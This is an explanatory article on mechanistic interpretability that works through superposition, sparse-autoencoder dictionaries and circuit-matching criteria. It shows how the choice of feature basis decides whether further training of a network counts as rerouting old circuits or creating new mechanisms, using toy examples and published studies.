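# How the choice of feature basis decides whether a trained neural network has the same circuit as before

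## Features, superposition, dictionaries and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. Developers usually train a network further after its first round of training, on instructions, on a new subject, or by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct outputs. When the network gains a new ability, researchers ask whether the extra training connected existing parts or added a new one. The answer depends on what counts as a part, and for most networks the analyst has to choose.

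### One model, two verdicts

In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers, the architecture behind current language models, to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. An atomic problem needs one rule, such as proving "p and q" from proofs of p and of q. A compositional problem needs two rules. For example, to prove "(p and q) or r" without a proof of r, the model has to choose the left side of the "or" and then prove "p and q". Sheng and Fu trained some of the models on atomic proofs alone, then used reinforcement learning to train them on compositional ones.

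Suppose such a model ends up solving the combined problems, and one analyst finds that it does so with components that play no part in the single-rule problems. The analyst concludes that training built something new. Sheng and Fu found evidence of this kind when they compared several starting points for the reinforcement learning. The largest gains in accuracy came with the largest share of such extra components. When they switched these components off in a sparse model (one with most of its weights held at zero), accuracy on the combined problems fell, while accuracy on the single-rule problems largely held up.

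The second analyst is not convinced, because both sets of components come from the same finished model. The comparison therefore does not show that the extra components were missing before the reinforcement learning. They may already have computed the same thing then, and the training may only have connected them to the task.

Behavioural experiments have not settled the matter either. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) took a model that could already perform two string transformations and found that reinforcement learning taught it unseen combinations, including chains of more than two. They call these "genuinely new skills", acquired by composing old ones. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result in tension with theirs. On chained arithmetic problems, reinforcement learning enabled a model to solve longer chains if its earlier supervised examples had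 included two-part chains, but brought no improvement if they had not, even though the model had every sub-skill. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied a puzzle in which the model must build a target number from given numbers, and describe the gains on larger puzzles as reuse of subtasks.

These experiments show when an ability appears. A new ability can still rely entirely on parts the network already had, and Yuan and colleagues' wording allows for this, so settling the dispute requires examining the inside of the network.

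### Activations, directions and the residual stream

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, every token has an activation vector, a list of n numbers that defines a point in n-dimensional space. A direction is an arrow of length one in that space, and the dot product of an activation vector with a direction measures how far the vector extends along that direction.

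For circuits, the most important of these vectors is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a running sum. It starts as the token's embedding, the vector that represents the token at the model's input. Each later layer reads the stream through a linear map, computes an output, and adds that output back to the stream. Attention heads move information between tokens. Each head reads the stream at one token and adds to it at another, independently of the other heads. Neurons, which are in the MLP blocks, apply a nonlinear function at a single token.

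Because each component only adds its output to the stream, multiplying an early component's output weights by a later component's input weights gives the strength of the direct connection between them, however many layers apart they are. Elhage and colleagues call this product the virtual weights.

The coordinate axes of the residual stream are arbitrary. If one rotates the whole space, and rotates every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model behaves exactly as before. The analyst therefore has to search for the meaningful directions. An MLP block also typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the stream carries the output of a hundred neurons for each of its dimensions.

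### Features and superposition

Here, a feature means a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as "this text is base64" (base64 is a way of writing binary data in letters and digits). This definition is imprecise. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. "Any function of the input" is too broad because it includes "cat plus car", which looks like a mixture of two features. "Any property that people understand" excludes properties nobody understands yet. They settled, loosely, on properties to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and conceded that this is slightly circular.

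The usual working hypothesis is that each feature has a direction, and that an activation vector h is approximately a weighted sum of these directions:

h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_m w_m

Here wᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is its value on the current input. A space of n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions. If m is larger than n, some feature directions overlap, and a reading along one of them picks up part of another. Storing more features than the layer has dimensions is called superposition.

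"Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) demonstrated superposition in small trained networks and traced the idea to earlier speculation and to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. In one experiment, a network had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, meaning active on most inputs, the network kept only the two most important, at right angles. At 80% sparsity it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

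*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition. It requires that the feature directions overlap and that a single decoder can recover every feature's value to within a stated tolerance. Under this definition, a neuron that responds to several features does not prove superposition. For example, if two perpendicular features each align with their own neuron, rotating both features by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both, but the directions remain perpendicular and no information is lost.

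### Three directions in a plane

The smallest useful example has three features and two dimensions. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, write it out in coordinates:

w₁ = (1, 0)  
w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2)  
w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The three arrows have length one and are 120 degrees apart. Toy networks form this triangle during training, and each feature in it gets two-thirds of a dimension by the measure Elhage and colleagues used in 2022.

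The arrows sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all three coefficients gives the same point. For example, the point (1/3, 0) can be written as (1/3)w₁, as w₁ + (2/3)w₂ + (2/3)w₃, or as −(1/3)w₂ − (1/3)w₃. Ivanitskiy and colleagues let the arrows stand for red, green and blue, so the first two expansions are a dark red and a salmon pink that share one vector. An analyst who has only the vector cannot tell which colour produced it.

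An extra rule can make the expansion unique. Suppose that no coefficient may be negative and at most two may be nonzero. The smallest coefficient must then be zero, and only one value of c makes it so. This rule also removes salmon and white from the palette, because they need all three colours.

The same holds at any size. If m directions span n dimensions, the coefficient vectors for which the weighted directions sum to zero form a space of m − n dimensions, and adding any of them to one valid expansion gives another. The triangle leaves one degree of freedom, and a list of 4,096 directions for a layer of 512 neurons leaves 3,584. Sparsity, the requirement that few coefficients be active at once, selects one of these expansions. It is an assumption about the network that cannot be confirmed from the activation vector alone.

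Even when an activation has a unique expansion, a decoder still has to find it, and a simple decoder can fail to do so. Suppose the decoder takes the dot product of the activation with each arrow and applies a ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. If only w₁ is active, with value t, the dot products are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and the decoder recovers the values exactly. If w₁ and w₂ are both active with value 1, the dot products are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so it returns half the true value for each. If all three are equally active, the activation is zero, and as Shi and colleagues point out, no decoder can distinguish that input from one with no active features.

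The choice of decoder affects claims that a feature is new. Shi and colleagues analyze two features that point in opposite directions along one dimension, each active independently with probability p. A ReLU decoder explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, about 99% when p is 0.01. The best linear decoder explains 50%, however rare the features are. An analyst who declared a feature absent from the earlier network because a linear probe scored poorly could therefore be wrong.

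### Learning a dictionary

Researchers have to find the feature directions in a trained network. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) treated this search as sparse dictionary learning, an older problem in signal processing. The goal is to find a list of directions, called a dictionary, from which every activation can be rebuilt using only a few of them. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons and analysed a dictionary of 4,096 entries in detail.

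Both used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that takes in an activation vector x and tries to reproduce it. In the notation of Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, it has two halves:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)  
x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder, in the first line, turns the n numbers in x into m coefficients, where m is usually much larger than n. Each row of W_enc computes one coefficient, b_enc shifts the point at which that coefficient becomes active, and σ is a ReLU or a similar function that keeps the coefficients non-negative and mostly zero. The decoder, in the second line, rebuilds the activation. Its columns are the dictionary's directions, and x̂ is the sum of these directions weighted by the coefficients, plus a constant b_dec.

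Training minimises a loss with two main terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises activity. In the original design, S is the sum of the coefficients, and λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. That design also fixes every decoder column at length one, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the columns, without making the coefficients any sparser. Later, TopK SAEs kept only the k largest coefficients, so they need no sparsity penalty. Some later designs also add a third term to revive entries that have stopped activating.

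The loss has no term for what the rest of the network does with x. The encoder is also deliberately weak, because Bricken and colleagues worried that a stronger algorithm might use the activations to recover features that the network itself cannot access.

A latent is one entry of a learned dictionary, with its encoder row and decoder column. The literature often calls latents "features", which is confusing because a latent is part of the SAE, while a feature is part of the network. The two may coincide, but a larger SAE trained on the same activations may split one latent into several narrower ones, or have a single latent for "blue square" where a smaller SAE combined "blue" with "square". Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

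Good evaluation scores do not show that an SAE has found the features a network uses. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. They also distinguish three claims that analysts tend to conflate: that a decoder can recover a feature's value, that someone has found the feature's direction, and that changing the feature alters behaviour through the proposed pathway. An analyst can establish either of the first two claims without establishing the next.

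### Circuits, and two ways to read a change

A circuit is a graph of units and the connections between them that together produce a behaviour. In older work, the units are attention heads and neurons. Sheng and Fu's core circuits, for example, consist of MLP neurons and the output channels of attention heads. They searched for a small set of these units with which the model still predicted the correct proof step after they ablated all the others. More than one set can pass such a test, so preserved behaviour does not identify a unique circuit. But the architecture determines the candidate units, so two analysts of the same model can at least agree on those.

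In a circuit over latents, the units are dictionary entries and an edge records the effect of one latent on a later one. When the effect passes directly through the residual stream, its strength is the dot product of the earlier latent's decoder column with the later latent's encoder row. This is the virtual-weight calculation with latents in place of neurons. Such graphs can be far easier to read, because a latent often responds to one recognisable thing where a neuron responds to several. But the candidate units come from the SAE, so training another dictionary changes them even though the network stays the same. Anything the dictionary fails to reconstruct has no unit unless the analyst adds one for the error.

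The two analysts disagree about whether training caused rerouting or created a new mechanism. Rerouting means that training kept the old units and changed the connections among them. A new mechanism means that training added units or computations that the earlier network did not have.

The triangle is enough to produce both reports. Suppose that before the extra training, a network writes w₁ on inputs that need one skill and w₂ on inputs that need the other, but never both together. After the training, it writes both on combined problems, giving the activation w₁ + w₂ = (1/2, √3/2). An analyst using the dictionary {w₁, w₂, w₃} sees two old latents active at once and reports rerouting. A second analyst's dictionary has a fourth entry, u, which points along (1/2, √3/2). Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation exactly, but the second uses one active latent instead of two, so the sparsity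 penalty falls from 2λ to λ and training the SAE favours u. The cosine similarity of u (the dot product of two directions of length one) is only 1/2 with w₁ and with w₂, and −1 with w₃. The second analyst therefore finds nothing similar to u in the old dictionary and reports a new mechanism.

Both descriptions fit the activation perfectly, so choosing between them requires other evidence, which may come from how later components use the activation. A neuron that reads along u and fires only above 1/2 receives exactly 1/2 from either skill alone and 1 from the two together, so it responds only to the combination. Training added a computation if the earlier network had no such neuron, but only supplied the input that makes the neuron fire if it was already there.

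## Stating what would count as the same circuit

An analyst can look for the neuron that reads along u in the earlier weights to learn whether training built it or only began to supply it with input. To compare whole circuits, the analyst must first decide what would make two circuits the same. There are at least five possible criteria, and a pair of networks can meet one and fail another.

### From same behaviour to same weights

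| Criterion | Two circuits count as the same if | Needs a feature basis? |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | they give the same output on every input in a stated set | No |
| Causal roles | both contain the same intermediate variables, and changing these has the same effects | Only for the variables under test |
| Graph | the same connections link the same features | Yes |
| Directions | the graphs match and each feature lies along the same direction | Yes, and common coordinates too |
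| Weights | every weight is equal | No |

Matching behaviour is the weakest criterion. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a post on a method for testing hypotheses about circuits, illustrates it with Quicksort and Mergesort, which both sort a list but do it differently. The two are extensionally equivalent, meaning that they give the same outputs for the same inputs. Intensional equivalence also requires the same implementation, and the other four criteria differ on what counts as the same implementation.

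A test of causal roles can distinguish some networks that behave identically. For example, one network might compute XOR (true when exactly one of A and B is true) as "A or B, but not both", while another computes it as "A without B, or B without A". Only the first has an intermediate variable for "A or B" that an experimenter could overwrite. But the test covers only the variables that the analyst names, while a graph has to account for every feature that contributes. Two networks can therefore agree on the named variables and still have different graphs.

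Rotating the whole activation space, along with the matrices that read from and write to it, changes every direction but not the graph. Doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias and halving its output weights changes the weights, but the neuron still reads and writes along the same directions.

A network that has gained an ability fails the behaviour test on the new task, and almost any training makes it fail the weights test. So the two tests that need no feature basis cannot distinguish rerouting from a new mechanism. That requires matching units and connections between two graphs, which in turn requires a feature basis to define the units.

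This also means the ranking doesn't always hold. Equal weights guarantee equal graphs only if the analyst uses the same dictionary throughout. Two SAEs fitted to the same frozen network can have different latents, which give that network two different graphs.

### Dividing a changed connection into parts

Suppose the analyst has settled on units and wants to know how much of a change is new wiring. Let latent i have the decoder direction d_i, let a later latent j have the encoder direction e_j, and let W be the weights that carry activations from the place where i writes to the place where j reads. The strength of the connection is

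A_ji = e_jᵀ W d_i

From right to left, the formula describes latent i writing d_i, W transforming it, and e_j measuring how much of the result arrives at j. On the direct path between two latents on the residual stream, W is the identity, so the formula is the dot product already given. If the later unit is an ordinary neuron, e_jᵀW is its row of input weights. The formula covers only the linear path and omits the effects of any nonlinearities along the way.

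Now let training change W to W + ΔW, and let the matching latent in the new dictionary point along d_i + Δd_i. With e_j held fixed, the connection changes by

ΔA_ji = e_jᵀ ΔW d_i + e_jᵀ W Δd_i + e_jᵀ ΔW Δd_i

The first term, the weight term, is the change that would have occurred if only the weights had moved. The second, the direction term, is the change if only the direction had moved. The third is a cross term, which is zero unless both moved.

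The cross term is the difficulty. For example, suppose a neuron has input weights (1, 0) and a latent points along (1, 0), so their connection is 1. After training, the neuron's weights are (1, 1) and the latent points along (0.6, 0.8), so the connection rises by 0.4 to 1.4. The weight term is 0, because the weights changed only in the second coordinate, where the old direction is 0. The direction term is −0.4 and the cross term is 0.8.

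The share of the increase attributed to new wiring depends on how the analyst divides the cross term. Updating the weights first and the direction second gives 0 from the weights and 0.4 from the direction, so none of the increase comes from new wiring. Updating the direction first gives −0.4 from the direction and 0.8 from the weights, so new wiring accounts for twice the total increase. Averaging the two orders, which splits the cross term in half, gives 0.4 from the weights and 0 from the direction, so all of the increase comes from new wiring. The arithmetic is correct in all three cases. They differ because the cross term belongs jointly to the weights and the direction, and any rule for dividing it is a convention.

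After light training, the shared term can be ignored if Δd_i is small, because it is then the product of two small changes. But d_i comes from an SAE, and refitting the SAE can move d_i a long way even when the network has barely changed. Using one dictionary for both networks sets Δd_i to zero and assigns the entire change to the weights, which is again the analyst's decision. If e_j changes too, the expansion has seven terms, and four of them are shared.

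### The blue square

Here is a network small enough to check by hand. Its hidden layer has two units. The first, x₁, is 1 if a picture is blue and 0 otherwise, and the second, x₂, is 1 if it shows a square. So blue = (1, 0) and square = (0, 1). Before the extra training, the output neuron has zero weights and stays silent. After it, the neuron computes

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

A blue circle gives 0, a red square gives 0, and a blue square gives 1. Training changed the neuron's two input weights from 0 to 1 and its bias from 0 to −1, but did not change the hidden layer.

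With the dictionary {blue, square}, both latents are old and their connections to the output neuron each went from 0 to 1, which looks like rerouting.

Another analyst fits a new dictionary after training, on data with plenty of blue squares, and it has a third entry b = (1, 1)/√2. Using b lowers the sparsity penalty, as using u did in the triangle, because one coefficient of √2 replaces two that add up to 2. The connection from b to the output neuron is √2, so on a blue square the neuron receives √2 × √2 = 2, and subtracting 1 for the bias gives the correct output. The entries for blue and square still have connections of strength 1, but neither can push the neuron above zero alone, and neither is active on a blue square. A graph of what drives the output therefore contains one latent, with its own connection and no predecessor in the old dictionary. (Its cosine similarity with both blue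 and square is 0.71, so it would have a predecessor under a lenient matching threshold.) This looks like a new mechanism, although the weights and outputs are the same as before.

If the analyst had also fitted the larger dictionary to the earlier network on the same pictures, b would have appeared there too, because the hidden layer never changed.

| Dictionary before training | Dictionary after training | What the comparison shows | Verdict |
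|---|---|---|---|
| {blue, square} | {blue, square} | two old latents, each with a connection that rose from 0 to 1 | rerouting |
| {blue, square} | {blue, square, blue square} | one latent with no predecessor, connected with strength √2 | new mechanism |
| {blue, square, blue square} | {blue, square, blue square} | one old latent active on blue squares, with a connection that rose from 0 to √2 | rerouting |

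In the last row, the SAE does the computation that recognises blue squares, not the earlier network. An SAE encoder that works for this dictionary computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) for blue, ReLU(x₂ − x₁) for square, and √2 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) for blue square. Up to the factor √2, the last of these is the formula that the output neuron learned in training.

So the "rerouting" verdicts also leave something out. Before training, no neuron in this network responded to the combination, and afterwards one did, whichever feature dictionary the analyst uses. If a new computation counts as a new mechanism, training produced one here, consisting of a single neuron. An analyst who writes "only the connections changed" is counting the neuron's new threshold as a connection.

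### How many explanations fit one network

If SAEs caused all of these problems, going back to neurons might solve them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) used neurons, in networks small enough to try nearly every explanation, to find out whether the field's usual tests would rule out all but one.

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, which they trained to compute XOR. They searched it in two ways. In the circuit-first search, they listed every subnetwork, ran each on its own, and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in those subnetworks as a logic gate that matched its activations. In the algorithm-first search, they began with a formula for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could represent its intermediate gates. They tested each candidate by replacing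 the activations of those neurons with the values from another input and checking whether the output changed as the formula predicts.

The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 readings each, or 45,543 in total. (The paper's illustration of this network gives 25 unique readings without explaining the difference, but the larger figure agrees with the average.) The algorithm-first search tested only two formulas. Both passed perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 ways. Most of these explanations are incompatible with one another.

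As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect minimal mapping.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to language models, as Méloux and colleagues concede, because the tasks are Boolean and the networks tiny. The 85 circuits were also not required to be minimal, so some presumably differ only in parts that do very little. When a network had to learn several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, up to about four gates, so language models may have fewer explanations because they learn a great many tasks. However, Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last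 few layers alone.

Preferring the smallest circuit does not remove the problem. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity did not single out one explanation. Arcuschin and a co-author showed that a circuit can pass a well-known set of metrics for being faithful (it behaves like the full model), complete (it leaves out nothing relevant) and minimal (it has no idle parts), yet contain a smaller circuit that also passes.

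An analyst could extract one of the 85 circuits from the XOR network on Monday and a different one on Tuesday, even though the network had not changed. If the network had been trained in between, the difference would have looked like an effect of training.

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic option of accepting any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. This seems reasonable for many purposes, but it is less helpful here because the readings of the blue-square network predict the same outputs and differ on whether training built anything.

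### When sparsity does determine the dictionary

Defenders of dictionaries can reasonably reply that the blue-square layer has two dimensions and both features are active at once, so its activations are not sparse in any useful sense. Mathematicians have proved that activations can determine the feature directions in a large layer where few features are active at a time.

A dictionary is never strictly unique, since one can always reorder or rescale its entries. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) therefore calls a decomposition "essentially unique" if every alternative differs from it only in those two ways. The classic result for overcomplete dictionaries is in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011). Suppose each activation combines at most k of m directions, and any 2k of the directions are linearly independent (the spark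 condition). Two different combinations of k directions then never give the same activation. If the set of activations is also sufficiently varied, any other dictionary of m entries that rebuilds the activations using at most k entries for each is essentially the same dictionary, even if it was not assumed to satisfy the spark condition.

The case k = 2 shows why this is plausible. Activations that contain blue and square in varying amounts fill out a plane, and activations that contain blue and striped in varying amounts fill out another. The two planes meet in a line, which is the direction of blue, so the activations determine that direction without anyone having to choose it.

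Later work extends the guarantee to noisy activations, which real networks have. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) proves that the error in the recovered dictionary grows only in proportion to the noise. The true number of features in a network is also unknown. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) has a theorem that covers this case, including when there are more features than dimensions, and in effect identifies the smallest sufficient set of features. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that sparsity and the spark condition together make it possible to recover individual features from neurons that respond to several things, and offers this as an explanation of why SAEs work.

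If these conditions hold in both networks, much of the problem goes away, because two analysts who each find a sufficiently sparse dictionary of the right size have found the same one. A latent with no predecessor then reflects a change in the activations, not just a change of dictionary.

Checking the spark condition on the independence of the directions is computationally intractable in general, so people usually work with mutual coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions. A standard result guarantees a unique sparse combination if k is less than (1 + 1/μ)/2. For the triangle of three arrows in a plane, μ is 1/2 and the guarantee covers one active feature. For 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions, even the best possible arrangement has μ of about 0.041, which allows twelve. A single pair of latents with a cosine similarity of 0.5 reduces that to one. These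 are worst-case limits, and most combinations are recoverable well beyond them. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes it as "poorly understood" whether the dictionaries that SAEs learn meet such conditions.

A dictionary that contains blue, square and the composed latent b fails the spark condition for k = 2. Because b is a combination of the other two, the three directions are linearly dependent however many dimensions the layer has. The theorems apply if the true dictionary is {blue, square} and the alternatives have the same number of entries, but an analyst can still train a longer one. Choosing the smallest sufficient set would give {blue, square}, but SAE training does not work that way. The analyst sets the number of entries, and the loss falls when fewer of them are active.

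The amount of data is another obstacle. The 2011 paper's random sampling procedure, which achieves uniqueness with 95% probability, needs about 500 million samples for 4,096 directions with two active at a time. With ten active, it needs about 8 × 10³¹, more than any training set will ever hold. These sample sizes are sufficient, but nobody has shown that they are necessary.

Finally, an SAE does not solve the problem that the theorems describe. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* says that an SAE's encoder is nearly linear and probably too simple to find the sparsest combination, even with the right dictionary. The reconstruction error is also considerable. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a running thread, the interpretability researcher estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a language model usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained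 with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. With this much noise, it is less reassuring that error grows in proportion to the noise.

### Features that occur together

Some features, such as being blue and being square, are more or less independent, but many are not. Elephants, for example, tend to come with trunks. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) analyses recovery on the assumption that features are active independently of one another, and *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* notes that most recent uniqueness results assume some probability distribution over which entries are active. These results do not automatically extend to features that tend to occur together.

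The 2011 theorem assumes no such distribution, so correlation alone does not invalidate it, but it does require enough different combinations of features. If square only ever occurs with blue, square's direction lies in just one plane. No second plane intersects that plane along square's direction, so any other direction in the plane would fit equally well. How much variety the theorem requires is still an open question.

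SAE training can fail even where the theorem holds. Suppose every square in the data is blue, so the only activations are (1, 0) and (1, 1). The dictionaries {blue, square} and {blue, b} both have two entries and both reconstruct the data exactly. The sparsity penalty for a blue square is 2 with the first dictionary and √2 with the second, so the penalty selects {blue, b}, and square has no entry of its own. If the further training includes red squares, a dictionary fitted afterwards needs an entry for square. That entry will look like something the further training added, even if the hidden unit x₂ has not changed.

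### The elephant and its attributes

All of these theorems also assume that an activation is a sum of features, each multiplied by the value that the network's circuits read. Bushnaq doubts this. He says that even if each feature is a single number that a circuit can read along a direction, the features need not add up to the activation.

His counterexample is a language model with features for a thousand animals, all in a fifty-dimensional subspace. The same subspace has fifty directions for attributes such as size and furriness, and each animal is a particular combination of values for those attributes. Some circuits read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants. Others read an attribute direction, such as the circuit that connects furry animals with allergies. An analyst can write the activation as a sum of animals or as a sum of attributes, but adding the two sums together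 gives twice the activation.

In an animal dictionary, the elephant-fact circuit has one clean connection, and a circuit that reads size has a thousand small ones. In an attribute dictionary, the size circuit has one clean connection and the elephant circuit has fifty connections. Bushnaq also considers a dictionary with all 1,050 directions at half strength, and finds it worse than either because every circuit then gets half of its input from the expected entry and half from many others.

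Adam Newgas objected in a comment, siding with another commenter, chanind. He argued that if "elephant" is only grey plus big plus mammal and so on, then the model has no fundamental notion of an elephant. Suppose, he said, that fine-tuning teaches the model which animals' names score well in Scrabble by fitting one more attribute into the space. The old circuit for "afraid of mice" still checks for grey, big and mammal, because the new data had nothing about fears. Circuits that form during fine-tuning check for grey, big, mammal and high-scoring. A tool that had labelled the old bundle "elephant" could no longer easily describe the model. If the model had a component for elephant separate from its attributes, the old and new circuits would both use it, and one could meaningfully say that they had something in common.

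If the old bundle has fifty perpendicular attributes of equal size and the new one adds a fifty-first, their cosine similarity is √(50/51), or about 0.99. They would count as the same feature under almost any matching threshold, and the comparison would show the old elephant feature with a new connection. But only the new circuit responds to the Scrabble attribute.

Bushnaq replied that this was a good example, and that a tool that treated the two as one feature would be a bad tool. It should show two circuits that read related but distinct features. But he did not think the problem was specific to bundles. Fine-tuning might slightly shift a model's ordinary elephant direction because some newly learned features interfere with it. New circuits would read the shifted direction, while old ones might keep reading the original. He added that Newgas seemed to care whether the difference between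 the two directions has a meaning, as "high-scoring" does. Bushnaq did not see why that should matter if the tool is precise enough to detect the difference.

Bushnaq seems right that the problem is more general than Newgas's version of it, but his remedy has a drawback. A tool that reports a cosine similarity of 0.99 and two distinct readers describes the network well without determining whether the new circuit uses an old unit. Someone still has to decide whether 0.99 is close enough to call the change rerouting rather than a new mechanism. Both cases are also thought experiments. Bushnaq guesses that circuits with different bases are very common in language models, but the argument does not depend on a measurement of any.

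He suggests starting from the computations, by splitting the weights into simple circuits and then inferring the features from the directions that those circuits read and write. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has since published a method of this kind for language models. In *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a post from June 2026, Bushnaq describes destroying a 67-million-parameter model's ability to predict German by fine-tuning one number, the multiplier on a single weight component related to German. The analyst can say exactly what this training changed without a dictionary of activations, although the component still comes from a decomposition that somebody had to choose.

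## Comparing attention heads and neurons before and after training

Analysts can avoid choosing a dictionary by comparing attention heads, MLP blocks and single neurons, which the architecture defines. Training changes the weights of these parts but doesn't add, remove or renumber them. Head 5 of layer 7 in the original model is still head 5 of layer 7 after fine-tuning, so analysts can pair the two without fitting an SAE or setting a matching threshold.

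Neurons are good candidates for natural units because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately, so rotating a layer of neurons would change what the network computes. This reasoning doesn't apply to the channels inside an attention head's output, whose axes are as arbitrary as those of the residual stream.

Attention heads and neurons give the analyst a fixed list of candidates for the circuit. The analyst still has to decide which of them belong to it, and whether two circuits match if they share the same units or only if they also share the same connections.

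### Same nodes, different edges

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B, a 24-layer language model, on five kinds of arithmetic problem that it initially did badly on. On addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, for example, accuracy rose from 18% to about 80%. They mostly used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones.

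They extracted a circuit of heads and MLP blocks at the start and at ten checkpoints during training. For each connection, they estimated how much the output would change if the connection carried its activation from a corrupted prompt, such as one with a minus sign in place of the plus. They kept the top-scoring 5% of connections, and then measured the average change from one checkpoint to the next:

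Δ_S = (1/n) Σ Δs_{t→t+1} / S₀

Here Δs is the number of nodes (or edges) that entered or left the circuit in one step, S₀ is the number in the initial circuit, and n is the number of steps. On the three tasks the paper highlights, edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. Edges also changed more than nodes under full fine-tuning and in two other models, GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B.

An analyst who compares nodes finds much the same circuit and reports rerouting, while one who compares edges finds a different circuit. Wang and colleagues call the result a "new circuit", but they mean that the connections are new, which this report calls rerouting.

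Nodes change less than edges partly because a node stays in the circuit as long as one of its edges does. Pythia-1.4B has about 410 nodes and at least 80,000 possible edges, so the top 5% of edges average about ten per node. If each of a node's ten edges independently had a 50% chance of dropping out, the node would lose all ten about one time in a thousand. In real circuits, edges are spread less evenly, and presumably many nodes have only one or two, which would explain why nodes change as much as they do.

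A node can also stay in the circuit while changing a lot internally. Each MLP block in this model is a single node with 8,192 neurons, and it counts as the same node even if training changes what half of them do.

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, compared circuits by their nodes and emphasised the new ones. They call a head "emergent" if the extraction selects it for the circuit after training but not before, even though the head itself exists in both models. Many heads were emergent after distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), although about two-thirds of the original circuit's heads and all of its MLP blocks remained. They also used different prompts for each model, extracting its circuit on text typical of that model.

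Their ablations gave mixed results. Switching off emergent heads in a distilled model of 1.5 billion parameters lowered its score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the score rose from 40.0% to 53.3%. When they instead fine-tuned a model on worked solutions, switching off about ten emergent heads reduced many scores to near zero. Those heads were clearly important to the model's performance, but the ablations do not establish that they computed anything new.

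### Eight shared heads, or almost none

Even whether two models use the same heads can depend on a detail of the comparison. Sheng and Fu used transformers with eight layers of 128 heads each. Some were dense, and in others they held between 25% and 90% of the weights at zero. They mainly compared a dense model with a 75% sparse one, both after reinforcement learning on the Lean proofs.

For each task, they counted how many of the circuit's attention connections passed through each head and took the ten heads with the highest counts. They compared the two models' sets with the Jaccard index, the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both sets. On proofs that both models solved, the index averaged 0.666, or about eight shared heads out of ten.

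However, many heads had the same count, and the program filled the remaining places in the order it listed the heads, which was the same for both models. When Sheng and Fu used the same circuits and counts but chose at random among tied heads, the overlap fell to 0.028, or about one shared head in every two comparisons.

In their July 2026 abstract, Sheng and Fu listed the set of selected heads among the summaries that "stay stable". In the revised text, they present the high overlap as dependent on the tie-breaking rule. Anyone who cites the July abstract as evidence that heads are a stable unit is relying on a claim that Sheng and Fu no longer make.

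Sheng and Fu also ranked the heads without using the counts, by intervening on each of the 1,024 heads in turn and measuring the effect on the loss. The two models' top-ten sets had an average Jaccard index of 0.00585 across the nine tasks, which is the value they would have if they shared one head on one task and none on the others. Random sets of ten would give 0.00534.

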